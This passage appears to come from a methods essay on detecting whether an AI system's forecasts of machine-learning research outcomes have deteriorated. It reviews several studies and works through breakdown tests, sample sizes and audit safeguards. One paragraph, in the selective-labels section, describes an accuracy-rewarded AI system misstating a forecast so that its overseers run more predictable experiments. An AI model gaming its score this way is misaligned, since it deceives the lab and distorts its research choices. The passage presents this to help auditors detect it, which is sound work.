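| Test restarted at every date | Has performance become worse recently? | Certain eventually, but at least 1/α outcomes away on average | The same as for a single start |

Continuous monitoring reduces power somewhat. In the hit-rate example, a single test planned for 37 outcomes would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 40%. The betting test has a 59% chance of raising an alarm within 37 outcomes and needs about 58 to reach 80%. However, it sometimes raises an alarm much earlier, and the analyst can keep testing if the first 37 outcomes are inconclusive.

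Betting tests can compare well with older monitoring methods. *Who Drifted* tried the Page–Hinkley test, a classical running-total method, with a threshold calibrated on data without a change. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms, but it took 295 observations to detect one artificial change, compared with 120 for a betting test. It detected a subtle real change in only 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other.

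Retrospective tests allow for serial correlation by estimating the long-run variance. A betting test needs no such estimate, but its null hypothesis may be stricter than the analyst intends. Suppose a forecaster alternates between equally long spells with hit rates of 80% and 40%. Her average is 60%, but a bad spell can still trigger an alarm. The alarm is correct if the null is that her hit rate never falls below 60%, but it does not show that her average is below 60%.

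After an alarm, the retrospective searches over split dates can estimate when the deterioration began. However, a significant result from such a search doesn't independently confirm the alarm. Monitoring stopped because the latest outcomes were unusually bad, so an ordinary 5% test on the same record will reject far more than 5% of the time even if the alarm was false. To confirm the deterioration, the analyst needs outcomes that arrive after the alarm.

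## How often AI systems predict research results correctly

AI research agents can propose machine-learning experiments much faster than anyone can run them, so their developers want to know which ideas will work before using computing time on them. Several groups have measured how well language models can predict this. The predictions can be checked like any other forecaster's, by running the experiments. Most of the headline accuracy figures fall between about 60% and 85%, but they are not directly comparable because the tasks and baselines differ so much.

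### Choosing the better of two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built questions from conference papers. Each question describes a research goal and two methods that the same paper compared, and the system has to pick the method that won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older methods and let it search for papers published before June 2024. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which contained at least one method published after that date.

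Language models often pick whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues showed the system each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as wrong. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once per pair and repeated its answer would score 50%. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52%, which they describe as no better than guessing. That score may understate its ability to predict results. If it gave contradictory answers on 30% of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 74% of the others. Some of the gain from fine-tuning could therefore come from more consistent answers.

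Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) also judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). This seven-pair lead is weak evidence that the system is better than the experts. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 23 pairs, and the lead would be only 1.5 standard errors.

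### The lower score on unpublished ideas

A model might do well on published ideas because it has seen related results, so Wen and colleagues also tested theirs on projects that had never appeared online. They took 35 ideas from an earlier study, about half proposed by a language model and half by NLP researchers, which experts had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. They paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%).

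The 95% confidence interval for this hit rate is 47% to 78%, which includes both 50% and 77%. If the system's true hit rate on such pairs were 77%, it would get 21 or fewer right about 6% of the time.

Even with a larger sample, this gap would not be evidence of deterioration, because the two sets differ in content and do not form an earlier and a later period. The unpublished ideas were all prompting methods, whereas the published pairs also covered fields such as computer vision and robotics. On the 45 published NLP pairs, which Wen and colleagues chose for their difficulty, the system scored 64.4%, almost the same as on the unpublished ideas. The simplest explanation for the lower score is that some questions are harder.

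The hit rate also depends on which kinds of ideas win. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features the system might rely on, such as whether an idea is more specialised than its rival. Across 289 such features, the system was right on an average of 81.3% of pairs when the winning idea had the feature more strongly, and 68.5% when it did not. If complex or specialised ideas started to lose more often, the hit rate could fall even if the system had not changed.

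For the unpublished pairs, 50% may also be the wrong score to compare against. If 22 of the 33 new ideas had lost to their baselines, always picking the baseline would have scored 67%.

### A test set from the same years as the training set

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried the same task with a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 10,619 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores, and tested it on another 869 pairs. They also counted contradictory answers as wrong. Qwen3-8B scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning.

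Mule and colleagues grouped the ideas on each leaderboard by publication year, then put about 80% of each group in the training set and 20% in the test set, so both sets cover the same years. The model could therefore learn from 2023 papers which techniques had succeeded, then be tested on a comparison from 2020. The result shows that the model can judge unfamiliar ideas from a familiar period, which is easier than forecasting.

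Newer methods tend to beat older ones. In the test set, the newer idea won in 55% of pairs and the older one in 21%, and the rest were from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when the years match, would score 67%, which is higher than GPT-5's score. The descriptions leave out dates, but a model may recognise newer techniques. The fine-tuned model was right on 84.9% of the pairs in which the newer idea was better and 69.7% of those in which the older one was.

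Mule and colleagues ran a later test with 705 pairs from leaderboards outside NLP and papers from 2024 onwards. The fine-tuned model scored only 45.7% and GPT-5 46.0%. The fine-tuned model's drop from the original test may not be due to the later dates, because the subject also changed and the later set includes near-ties, which the original set leaves out. Close comparisons are harder. In the original set, the model scored 70.9% on the closest group of pairs and about 85% on the others. On the 52 later pairs whose papers all date from 2025, it scored 53.8%, higher than on the later set as a whole, but the interval of about 41% to 67% means this is no evidence of a trend in either direction.

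### Predicting how much an idea will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected estimates of how much a change would affect a score, which picking a winner does not require. They had three models propose and implement 288 changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning competitions, with instructions to aim for an improvement in half of the cases and a plausible-looking failure in the other half. They then gave five models the current code, its score and the proposed change, and had them predict the new score. After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, they analysed the remaining 269 changes.

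| Model | Direction right | Share of variance explained (R²) | Slope of predicted on actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The 95% interval for the top score of 82% is 77–86% if the ideas are independent. It should probably be wider, because many of the ideas build on the same earlier solutions. Bansal and colleagues compare the models with random chance, but their data allow stricter baselines. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting no improvement would be right about 57% of the time. A forecaster who knew the proposing model's aim and assumed it would succeed would be right at most 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 did better than this without being told the aim.

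All five models understated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But even a well-calibrated forecaster does this, because the largest changes are partly due to things nobody could predict. If the best possible forecasts explain half of the variance, the slope in the table should be about 0.5.

Mincer and Zarnowitz's test of forecast rationality regresses outcomes on predictions, the reverse of the regression in the table. Its slope is R² divided by the table's slope, which gives 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the others. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1, the actual gain averaged about 0.8. By this standard its predictions were somewhat too extreme, and a user could have improved them by shrinking them by a fifth.

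Accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. With only about 34 ideas per task, a few large outcomes can dominate these R² values. Bansal and colleagues also ran each idea only once, so some of the unexplained variance is noise from training. Which model wrote the code seems to matter less. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, the results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 of them.

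### Predicting scores and using compute efficiently

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured two abilities, one of which was predicting an experiment's score. They selected 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs on four tasks, and gave each model the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores. They divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, if scores had changed by 0.04 on average and a prediction missed by 0.02, the scaled error was 0.5. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors could not dominate the results.

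| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Same as the last score | 0.608 |
| Same as the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Perfect knowledge of each experiment's average result | at least 0.211 |

The minimum error in the last row is above zero because repeating an experiment gives different results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this noise by running 24 experiments nine times each. They report that models have closed half of the gap between the last-score forecast and this minimum, which implies an error of about 0.41. The models have closed about 43% of the gap between the best-score forecast, which is harder to beat, and the minimum.

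The main result in *TasteVal* concerns the other ability, choosing and interpreting experiments well enough to make progress with little computing time. A model designs experiments, a separate AI agent runs them on one graphics processor, and Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time the model and human experts need to reach a given score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This corresponds to reaching the experts' final score in about 17 hours instead of 40.

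The multiplier of 2.3 is not a hit rate. It also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 predicts results better than experts do, because the prediction test had no human baseline. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the scaled prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year.

### How the available information changes the accuracy

A system's accuracy also depends on the information its users give it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models to measure how well Opus 5 ranked new experiments. They scored it on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a ranking unrelated to the actual order. Across five research settings, Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without past records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Two simple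 statistical methods that used the same records averaged 0.56 and 0.60.

Small trial runs also improve accuracy. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), three leading models chose the more promising of two candidate programs in 65–67% of 1,000 pairs, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when the system could first run experiments for five minutes, and to 84.0% when it had four hours.

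If a research group's archive grows or its system gets more time for trial runs, the system's hit rate can rise and hide a decline in the model's own judgement.

Simple baselines can also predict results well. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that statistics about a task already predict many of the scores on it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model trained on past training runs predicted better than a general curve-extrapolation method on two of three collections of pretraining runs. On the third, the language model's average error was 0.247, compared with 0.185 for the curve method.

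### Accuracy over the course of a research run

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) comes closest to providing a record through time. It uses logs of AI agents that improve a program step by step, keeping each change that raises the program's score. Ji and Ding built 366 pairs of proposed changes from 39 tasks and asked language models which change in each pair would do better. A judgement counted only if the model gave the same answer when the order of the two changes was swapped.

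The models were right in 82.8% of the judgements that counted when few successful changes were already in place, but in only 56.9% after three or more successes. After those successes, they also gave consistent answers on more pairs, 85% instead of 76%.

The models did not change during this 26-point fall. The questions probably became harder, since the average gain from a helpful change shrank from 3.6% early in the runs to 0.3% later. The mix of questions may have changed too. In 70 of the pairs, both changes worked and the model had to pick the larger gain. Models without any history were right on 67.4% of these and 79.5% of the others. A shift towards pairs where both changes worked could explain part of the fall but not all of it, because accuracy after the fall was 56.9%, which is below both figures.

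When Ji and Ding showed the models the results of similar past attempts, accuracy on the late pairs rose to 83.5%. The late pairs could therefore be predicted, but the models had lacked information that the run itself had produced. Ji and Ding acknowledge that their comparison is observational, and that later decisions may differ in difficulty and type of change. The comparison also pools many short runs, so it shows how accuracy varies with the stage of a project, not whether a system is getting worse from month to month.

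### What a test for deterioration would need

In most of these studies, the researchers collected a set of questions and ran each system on it in a single exercise. Breakdown and fluctuation tests need losses in date order. Much of the material for these tests already exists, but nobody has arranged it by date.

Wen and colleagues' data come closest, because they trained their system on older pairs and tested it on newer ones, as in the fixed scheme. An analyst could sort the 1,585 test pairs by publication date and compare the system's accuracy on the first half with its accuracy on the second. If the pairs were independent, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5 percentage points. Pairs from the same paper are probably correlated, so the fall would have to be larger for her to have the same chance of detecting it.

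She should not use the system's hit rate on its 6,000 training pairs as the reference, because a large model can memorise those answers. Older pairs that the system never trained on would be a fairer reference. For a fluctuation test, she could use GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, which answered the same questions, as the rival.

| Study | What is already there | What a breakdown test would still need | What a fluctuation test would still need |
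|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A fixed system and later test pairs | Older pairs kept out of training, and results in date order | Both systems' results in date order |
| Mule and colleagues | Publication years and several models' answers | Training only on earlier years, and later pairs of similar difficulty from the same field | Results in date order, with the same split by year |
| Bansal and colleagues | Five models' predictions for the same 269 ideas | New batches of ideas on the same tasks at later dates | The same batches, with at least two of the models predicting each one |
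| Jaffe and Sherburn | Numerical predictions, simple baselines and a noise estimate | One unchanged model predicting new experiments over many months | The same, with a baseline or second model alongside |

*TasteVal* plots models' prediction error against their release dates, with every model predicting the same 1,173 experiments. The chart can show that newer models predict better than older ones, but it can't show whether a model already in use has started to do worse on new experiments.

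## Auditing an automated researcher's hit rate step by step

No one appears to have published a breakdown or fluctuation test on the record of an AI system that predicts research results, so the procedure here is a proposal. It combines the standard tests with safeguards tried separately in several recent studies.

The closest published work is Liu (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*. Liu gave four AI agents simulated monthly stock returns and asked whether they had found a model that would beat the historical average. In the 110 datasets where nothing predicted returns, the agents still reported success 16–44% of the time, compared with 8% for a standard regression test. Liu measured these false-alarm rates at a single point in time, so they don't show whether the agents' verdicts get worse.

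Suppose a lab uses an AI system to predict, before each experiment, whether a new idea will beat the lab's current best method. An analyst who wants to know whether these predictions have deteriorated could proceed as follows:

1. Record each prediction, its probability and the rule for judging it before the experiment runs.
2. Fix a reference period, and choose a rival that predicts the same items.
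3. Score each result as a hit or a miss, and calculate the Brier score.
4. Test whether the hit rate has fallen since the reference period, whether the system has lost ground to the rival, and whether its stated probabilities are biased. Name one of these as the main test in advance.
5. Between these tests, run a betting test on the new outcomes as a continuous alarm.

### Recording the predictions

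AI systems rarely make checkable predictions unless someone asks for them. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, had a language model propose changes to machine-learning experiments and looked for six items in each proposal, including the direction and size of the expected effect and a result that would refute the idea. None of 60 ordinary proposals contained all six. When the model had to fill in a form with a field for each item, 59 of 60 did. In another of their experiments, the model answered in free text. Only 20 of 144 answers were complete when they asked for predictions, and 1 of 144 when they didn't. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but an audit should still use a form.

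For this audit, the form needs the predicted outcome, its probability, the date, the model version and the rule for judging the result. A usable rule might be "average accuracy over three runs, on this dataset, at least 0.5 points above the current best method, within 60 days". The rule should also cover failed implementations. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model review each experiment's report and removed those that the coding agent had not implemented properly. In an audit, whoever decides which experiments to remove should not know what the system predicted, because removing failed implementations only when they count as misses would raise the hit rate.

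The analyst should also record the system's first answer, because a lab that could ask repeatedly and choose which answer to keep could make its record look better. Ning and colleagues asked for the same forecasts twice, and in their molecular experiments the two answers differed by about half the typical forecast error. The analyst should keep the instructions fixed as well. In one of Liu's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it could beat the historical average in 61% of datasets after a sentence saying that earlier research had found a real signal, and in 32% after a sentence saying that success was very unlikely.

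Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, offers a stricter way to keep such a record for tools that claim to spot research topics before they take off. His protocol fixes four things before anyone can know the outcome: the date, the list of candidates, the rule for the verdict, and a comparison with random picks from the same candidates. A cryptographic fingerprint of the list, with a public timestamp, then proves that nobody changed the list later.

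A fingerprint doesn't stop someone from sealing ten lists and revealing only the best. Gracia therefore keeps withdrawn lists on record and declares each withdrawal. A lab can get similar protection by numbering its predictions consecutively and accounting for every number.

### Choosing the reference period and the rival

The analyst should fix the reference period by date or by number, such as the first 200 predictions. If she picks the best stretch, later performance will look worse even when nothing has changed. For example, if the true hit rate is always 70%, the best of five blocks of 200 predictions will have a hit rate of about 74% on average. Gracia measured a similar effect while developing his detector of emerging topics. The best combination of methods, chosen after the scores were known, found 88 fast-growing topics in 120 places, while the same procedure run blind found 82.

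The reference predictions must also be genuine forecasts. If the developers adjusted the system's instructions until it did well on those 200 items, its in-sample hit rate will probably be too high. Without such tuning, there is no fitted model, so the analyst needs no overfitting correction. She can also use a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, which the original theory excludes for models with estimated parameters.

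A good rival is an older model whose weights the lab has stored, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. It should predict every item at the same time as the system and with the same information. A second rival should always give the same answer, such as "no improvement". Its answer doesn't depend on the idea being tested, so its hit rate changes only when the mix of successes and failures changes.

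### A worked example

In the reference period, 140 of the system's 200 predictions come true, which is 70%. Of the next 100, 58 come true. The average loss rises from 0.30 to 0.42, so the average surprise loss is 0.12. The later losses have a variance of 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436, and the factor for the fixed scheme is 1 + 100/200 = 1.5. If the outcomes are independent,

t = √100 × 0.12 / √(1.5 × 0.2436) = 1.20 / 0.6045 = 1.985.

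This is above the critical value of 1.645, with a p-value of 2.4%. Using the variance of the reference losses (0.21) would give 2.14. The evidence for a fall is reasonably good, but the size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from less than 1 percentage point to about 24.

If the system gave every prediction a 70% chance of coming true, its average Brier score would rise from 0.210 to 0.258. The breakdown statistic for the Brier score would also be 1.985, because every miss adds 0.40 more to the score than a hit. The two measures give different results when the stated probabilities vary. If the system had raised all its probabilities to 90% while its hit rate stayed at 70%, the change would not appear in the hit rate, but the Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.25.

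The rival, an older model, was right on 64% of the reference predictions, so the system led by 6 percentage points. The example assumes that exactly one of the two is right on about 30% of the items. The table shows results for two possible values of the rival's later hit rate. The statistic for the change in the lead uses the breakdown formula with the loss differential in place of the loss. The rolling tests assume that hits are spread evenly within each period.

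| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in the hit rate | 1.985 | 1.645 |
| Change in the lead, if the rival stays at 64% | 1.80 | 1.645 |
| Change in the lead, if the rival falls to 53% | 0.15 | 1.645 |
| Fluctuation test, windows of 90 predictions | about 1.0 | 3.012 |
| Bias in the latest 100 predictions | 6.86 | 3.84 |
| Largest bias in any window of 90 predictions | 6.17 | 8.93 |

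If the rival stays at 64%, the system has declined relative to it, and something is probably wrong with the system. If the rival falls to 53%, the two have declined almost equally, and it is more likely that the questions became harder. Two models trained at about the same time may also decline together because their training data covers too little about newer techniques. Having a few human experts predict a sample of the items could help separate these explanations.

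The fluctuation test has little chance of detecting such small differences in a record of 300 predictions. With windows of 90, one forecaster would have to lead by about 17 points for the statistic to reach its critical value on average. A 6-point lead would require a record of about 2,500 predictions, even if the lead lasted a whole window. The example uses windows of 90 rather than 100 because Krueger's R function for this test only accepts windows that are a multiple of one tenth of the record.

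The bias test on the latest 100 predictions gives the clearest result because it compares the 58% hit rate with the stated 70%, which is known exactly, while the breakdown test compares it with an estimate from 200 outcomes. But 3.84 is the right critical value only if the analyst chose those 100 predictions in advance. The rolling version of the bias test, which searches the whole record, does not reject the null hypothesis.

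Three tests at the 5% level can raise a false alarm in up to 15% of stable records. To keep the total at 5%, the analyst could run each at 1.67%, but then the breakdown test's p-value of 2.4% would no longer be significant. She can instead run one test at the full 5% level if she names it as the main test in advance and reports the others only as supporting evidence.

### How many predictions an audit needs

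To compare two periods with n independent predictions each, the analyst can use the standard sample-size formula. For hit rates p₁ and p₂ and a one-sided 5% test with 80% power,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 70% to 60%, this is 6.18 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 280 predictions in each period. With 200 reference predictions and 100 later ones, as in the example, the test would detect such a fall only about half the time.

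A longer later period can't fully make up for a short reference period. With 200 reference predictions, the analyst needs about 420 later ones for 80% power. With fewer than 130 reference predictions, no number of later ones gives 80% power, because the reference hit rate is too uncertain.

Predictions from the same project often succeed or fail together, for example because they share a dataset or depend on the same mistaken assumption. If each project contributes k predictions and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the hit rate is larger by a factor of

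1 + (k − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With five predictions per project and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The breakdown statistic in the example then falls from 1.985 to 1.985/√1.8 = 1.48, and the result is no longer significant. A correlation of just over 0.11 would be enough to remove the significance.

The next table gives the number of predictions needed in each period.

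| Hit rate falls from 70% to | Independent predictions | 5 per project, correlation 0.2 | 10 per project, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,080 | 1,950 | 3,030 |
| 60% | 280 | 500 | 780 |
| 55% | 125 | 225 | 350 |
| 50% | 70 | 130 | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of predictions from one project carries no more information than five independent predictions. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 60%, the analyst therefore needs at least 56 projects in each period, however many predictions each project provides.

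The correlation can be much higher than 0.2. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had a language model vote repeatedly on which of two versions of a web page would win a real test with customers. Sixteen votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 by the same formula. Predictions about different ideas should be less correlated than repeated votes on the same test, but an analyst shouldn't assume they are independent.

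The simplest remedy is to treat projects as the unit of analysis. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) made forecasts for 52 topics at 12 dates each. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole topics at random, keeping all 12 dates together. An analyst can do the same with projects, and should also check whether one project dominates the result, especially for forecasts of numerical scores. In one of Ning and colleagues' experiments, a single dataset accounted for 6 of 144 cases but 37% of the total forecast error.

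Unreliable verdicts also raise the number of predictions needed. If 10% of verdicts are wrong at random, a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 60% will look like a fall from 66% to 58%, and the analyst needs about 450 predictions per period instead of 280. Verdicts can easily be wrong when methods differ only slightly. In Dooskin's main data, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests whose results were not statistically significant. Repeating each experiment a few times may therefore use computing time better than collecting more predictions.

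### When the lab tests only promising ideas

A lab that trusts its system will run the ideas the system recommends and drop the others, so most predictions of failure are never tested. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients receive the definitive examination.

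The hit rate then depends on which ideas the lab runs. Suppose the system recommends half of all ideas, and is right about 80% of those it recommends and 60% of those it rejects. If the lab runs only the recommended ideas, the hit rate is 80%. If it later buys more computers and runs everything, the hit rate falls to 70%, although the system is as good as before. Selection can also hide a real decline, because a lab that runs only the recommended ideas won't find out if the system starts rejecting good ones.

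A system rewarded for accuracy may learn to steer the lab toward ideas whose outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose idea A has a 50% chance of success and idea B a 5% chance. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25 for A and about 0.05 for B, where lower is better. If the system claims that A has only a 4% chance, the lab runs B, and the system gets a better expected score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring rules stop rewarding honesty when the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen option. One established remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen.

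The lab can run a random sample of the rejected ideas and weight each result by one over its chance of being run. Suppose the system recommends 300 of 1,000 ideas, and the lab runs all 300 plus a random 70 of the 700 others. The system is right about 240 of the 300 and 49 of the 70. The unweighted hit rate is 289/370, or 78%. Each rejected idea had a 1 in 10 chance of being run, so each one in the sample counts as ten, and the weighted hit rate is (240 + 490)/1,000, or 73%.

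This remedy is inefficient, because the 370 experiments estimate the overall hit rate only about as precisely as 130 experiments on randomly chosen ideas would. The lab also has to use computing time on ideas that its system predicts will fail. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests instead scoring forecasts of a proxy that people can observe whichever option they choose. A lab could run a short pilot of every idea and score the predictions against the pilot results. This works only if pilots are a good guide to the full experiments.

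### When results arrive late

Failures often show up earlier than successes. Suppose an automated researcher predicts that 100 ideas will succeed, and 70 eventually do. If all 30 failures fail within two weeks, but only half of the successes finish by then, the hit rate at two weeks is 35/65, or 54%. Comparing this with a complete reference period at 70% would show a fall of 16 points, even though the underlying hit rate hasn't changed.

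The analyst should therefore judge every prediction at the same age, for example 60 days, in both periods, and leave out any younger ones. For predictions still open at the deadline, she can calculate the best and worst case. Suppose that in the example 10 of the latest 100 predictions are still open, and 52 of the other 90 came true. The final hit rate could be from 52% to 62%, and the breakdown statistic would fall from 2.9 to 1.3 across that range. She would have to wait or report that the result depends on the open cases.

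Some forecasts take years to judge. On past data, Gracia's detector filled 85 of 120 places with fast-growing topics, compared with about 27 for random picks from the same candidates. But he developed it knowing which topics had grown, and the company that owns it has not published how it works. The real test is a set of six sealed lists, which he will judge in early 2029 and early 2030. Only two of the lists use the exact version tested on past data.

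Waiting longer doesn't help if the record of outcomes is incomplete. Li and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if a matching paper appeared within about four months. They note that an idea without a match may still appear later or outside the papers they collected. This is less of a problem when a lab audits its own experiments, because the lab can make sure that every experiment gets a result.

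### When the questions get harder or easier

How often a prediction comes true can change a lot from year to year. In Gracia's data, the share of research topics that shrank by at least 30% within three years rose from 3.6% for 2017 to 15.8% for 2022, while the share of fast-growing topics halved. He therefore shows each year separately and compares his lists with random picks from the same candidates. Comparing them with random picks from all topics would have made the detector look far better, because only about 2 of 120 such picks would have been fast-growing.

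Some fields are also harder to predict than others. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) tested an AI system that generates hypotheses from published papers. Ten topics produced successful hypotheses, and in eight of them the hypotheses had shifted less over time than in the median topic. The sample is small, but it suggests that moving into faster-changing fields could lower a system's hit rate.

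If the analyst knows the field of each prediction, she can calculate how much of a fall such a move explains. Suppose the 200 reference predictions in the example were as follows:

| | Reference predictions | Hit rate | Later predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fields | 150 | 74% | 25 |
| Fast-moving fields | 50 | 58% | 75 |
| Total | 200 | 70% | 100 |

If the hit rates in both kinds of field had not changed, the later predictions would have had a hit rate of 0.25 × 74% + 0.75 × 58% = 62%. So 8 of the 12 points come from the change in fields. The remaining 4 points are about half a standard error, so no evidence of a breakdown remains.

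This only works for differences that the analyst has recorded. The rival helps with the others because it faces the same questions. Without it, she would have to estimate how hard each question was. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI and human forecasters, does this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, according to Epoch AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's expert human forecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer entirely different ones, so the comparison depends on the adjustment. Good Judgment has an interest in how its own forecasters rank, but the point is sound.

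### When the model or the judge changes

Suppliers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. Liu could access two of his commercial agents only under undated names, so he could not assume they had stayed the same between experiments. He therefore repeated the original runs alongside the new ones. The false-alarm rates were 20% and 41%, compared with 16% and 44% before, so there was no sign of a large change.

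A lab can run the same kind of check by storing a set of old questions and asking the system to predict their results again every month. The results should be unpublished, because a newer model may have learned published ones in training. If the predictions change suddenly, the analyst should find out whether the supplier replaced the model.

When the lab knowingly switches to a new model, both models should predict the same items for a while. The new model may also need different instructions. Ning and colleagues gave 72 cases to two versions of DeepSeek's V4 model, with and without a written explanation of why the change in each case should work. With the explanation, the larger version's average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204, but the smaller version's rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

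After the switch, the analyst can keep the old reference period if the lab wants to know whether its forecasts are still as good as they were. To test whether the new model is deteriorating, she needs a new reference period. At 100 predictions a month, collecting 280 for that period and another 280 to compare with it takes almost six months, by which time the lab may have switched again. A lab that changes models often can therefore usually test only whether its forecasts are as good as they were in the old reference period.

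A change of judge can also change the hit rate. Li and colleagues had two language models decide whether later papers matched the same forecasts. For forecasts by GPT-4.1 based on a summary of the literature, the first judge found at least one match in 75.6% of cases and the second in 82.2%. For a forecaster they had trained themselves, the figures were 54.5% and 29.6%. Technical failures explain part of this larger gap, since the second judge gave no usable verdict in 72 of 624 cases. But even if all 72 had been matches, its figure would have risen only to about 41%. The rest of the gap could be due to partial failures in other cases or to a real difference between the judges.

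People's standards change as well. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers rated ideas in two waves, and each repeatedly rated the same control idea to reveal changes in their standards. Where a numerical rule is impossible, an audit can use the same method by having the current judge re-examine a random sample of old predictions without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the verdicts differ noticeably, one judge should score both periods again. If the judge fails to give a verdict, the audit should count that case separately, not as a miss.

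### When safe predictions inflate the hit rate

A system can get a high hit rate by always predicting the more common outcome. Dooskin's report, written for a company that sells predictions of web-page test results, illustrates the problem. In published collections of such tests, the new version usually wins, so always picking it would be correct about 75–85% of the time. A company could report that accuracy even if its product had no predictive skill.

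Dooskin's own judge was right on 75.8% of 33 tests where its votes were unanimous, which looked good by this measure. But the new version won 31 of those tests, so always picking it would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge was wrong all six times it chose the old version, and it missed both tests that the old version won.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

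κ = (hit rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

The chance rate is the hit rate expected if the predictions were shuffled at random among the tests. The judge picked the new version in 27 of 33 tests, so the chance rate is (27/33 × 31/33) + (6/33 × 2/33) = 0.78. This gives κ = (0.758 − 0.780)/(1 − 0.780) = −0.10, slightly worse than random. The judge's 75.8% hit rate is therefore no evidence of skill, though 33 tests are too few to rule it out.

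The same problem appears in predictions of research results. In one of Ning and colleagues' experiments, the model predicted the direction of 111 changes, and 109 of those predictions were for an improvement. It was right 58.6% of the time, while always predicting an improvement would have been right 57.7% of the time. In other settings, the safe prediction is failure. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes an automated research system for robot navigation whose experiments refuted about three quarters of its hypotheses, so always predicting failure would have been right about 75% of the time.

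Predicting the common outcome more often could mask a decline in a system's skill. To detect this, the analyst should compare the system's hit rate with that of a simple rival that always gives the same answer, and report the system's hit rate separately for predicted successes and predicted failures.

A forecaster can also avoid misses by making vague predictions. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how broad each forecast was without seeing the outcome. Of the most specific forecasts, 20.5% matched a later paper, compared with 40.6% of the broadest. Differences in the models and topics involved may explain part of this gap, but a broad forecast does have more ways to come true. Using a numerical rule to decide whether a forecast came true removes most of the room for vagueness.

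A system that can skip questions can also raise its hit rate by answering only the easy ones. On Dooskin's full set of 330 tests, κ was 0.14 when the judge had to answer every test and 0.29 when it answered only the 49% on which its votes agreed most. The system should therefore make a prediction for every idea, or the analyst should track the share it answers along with the hit rate.

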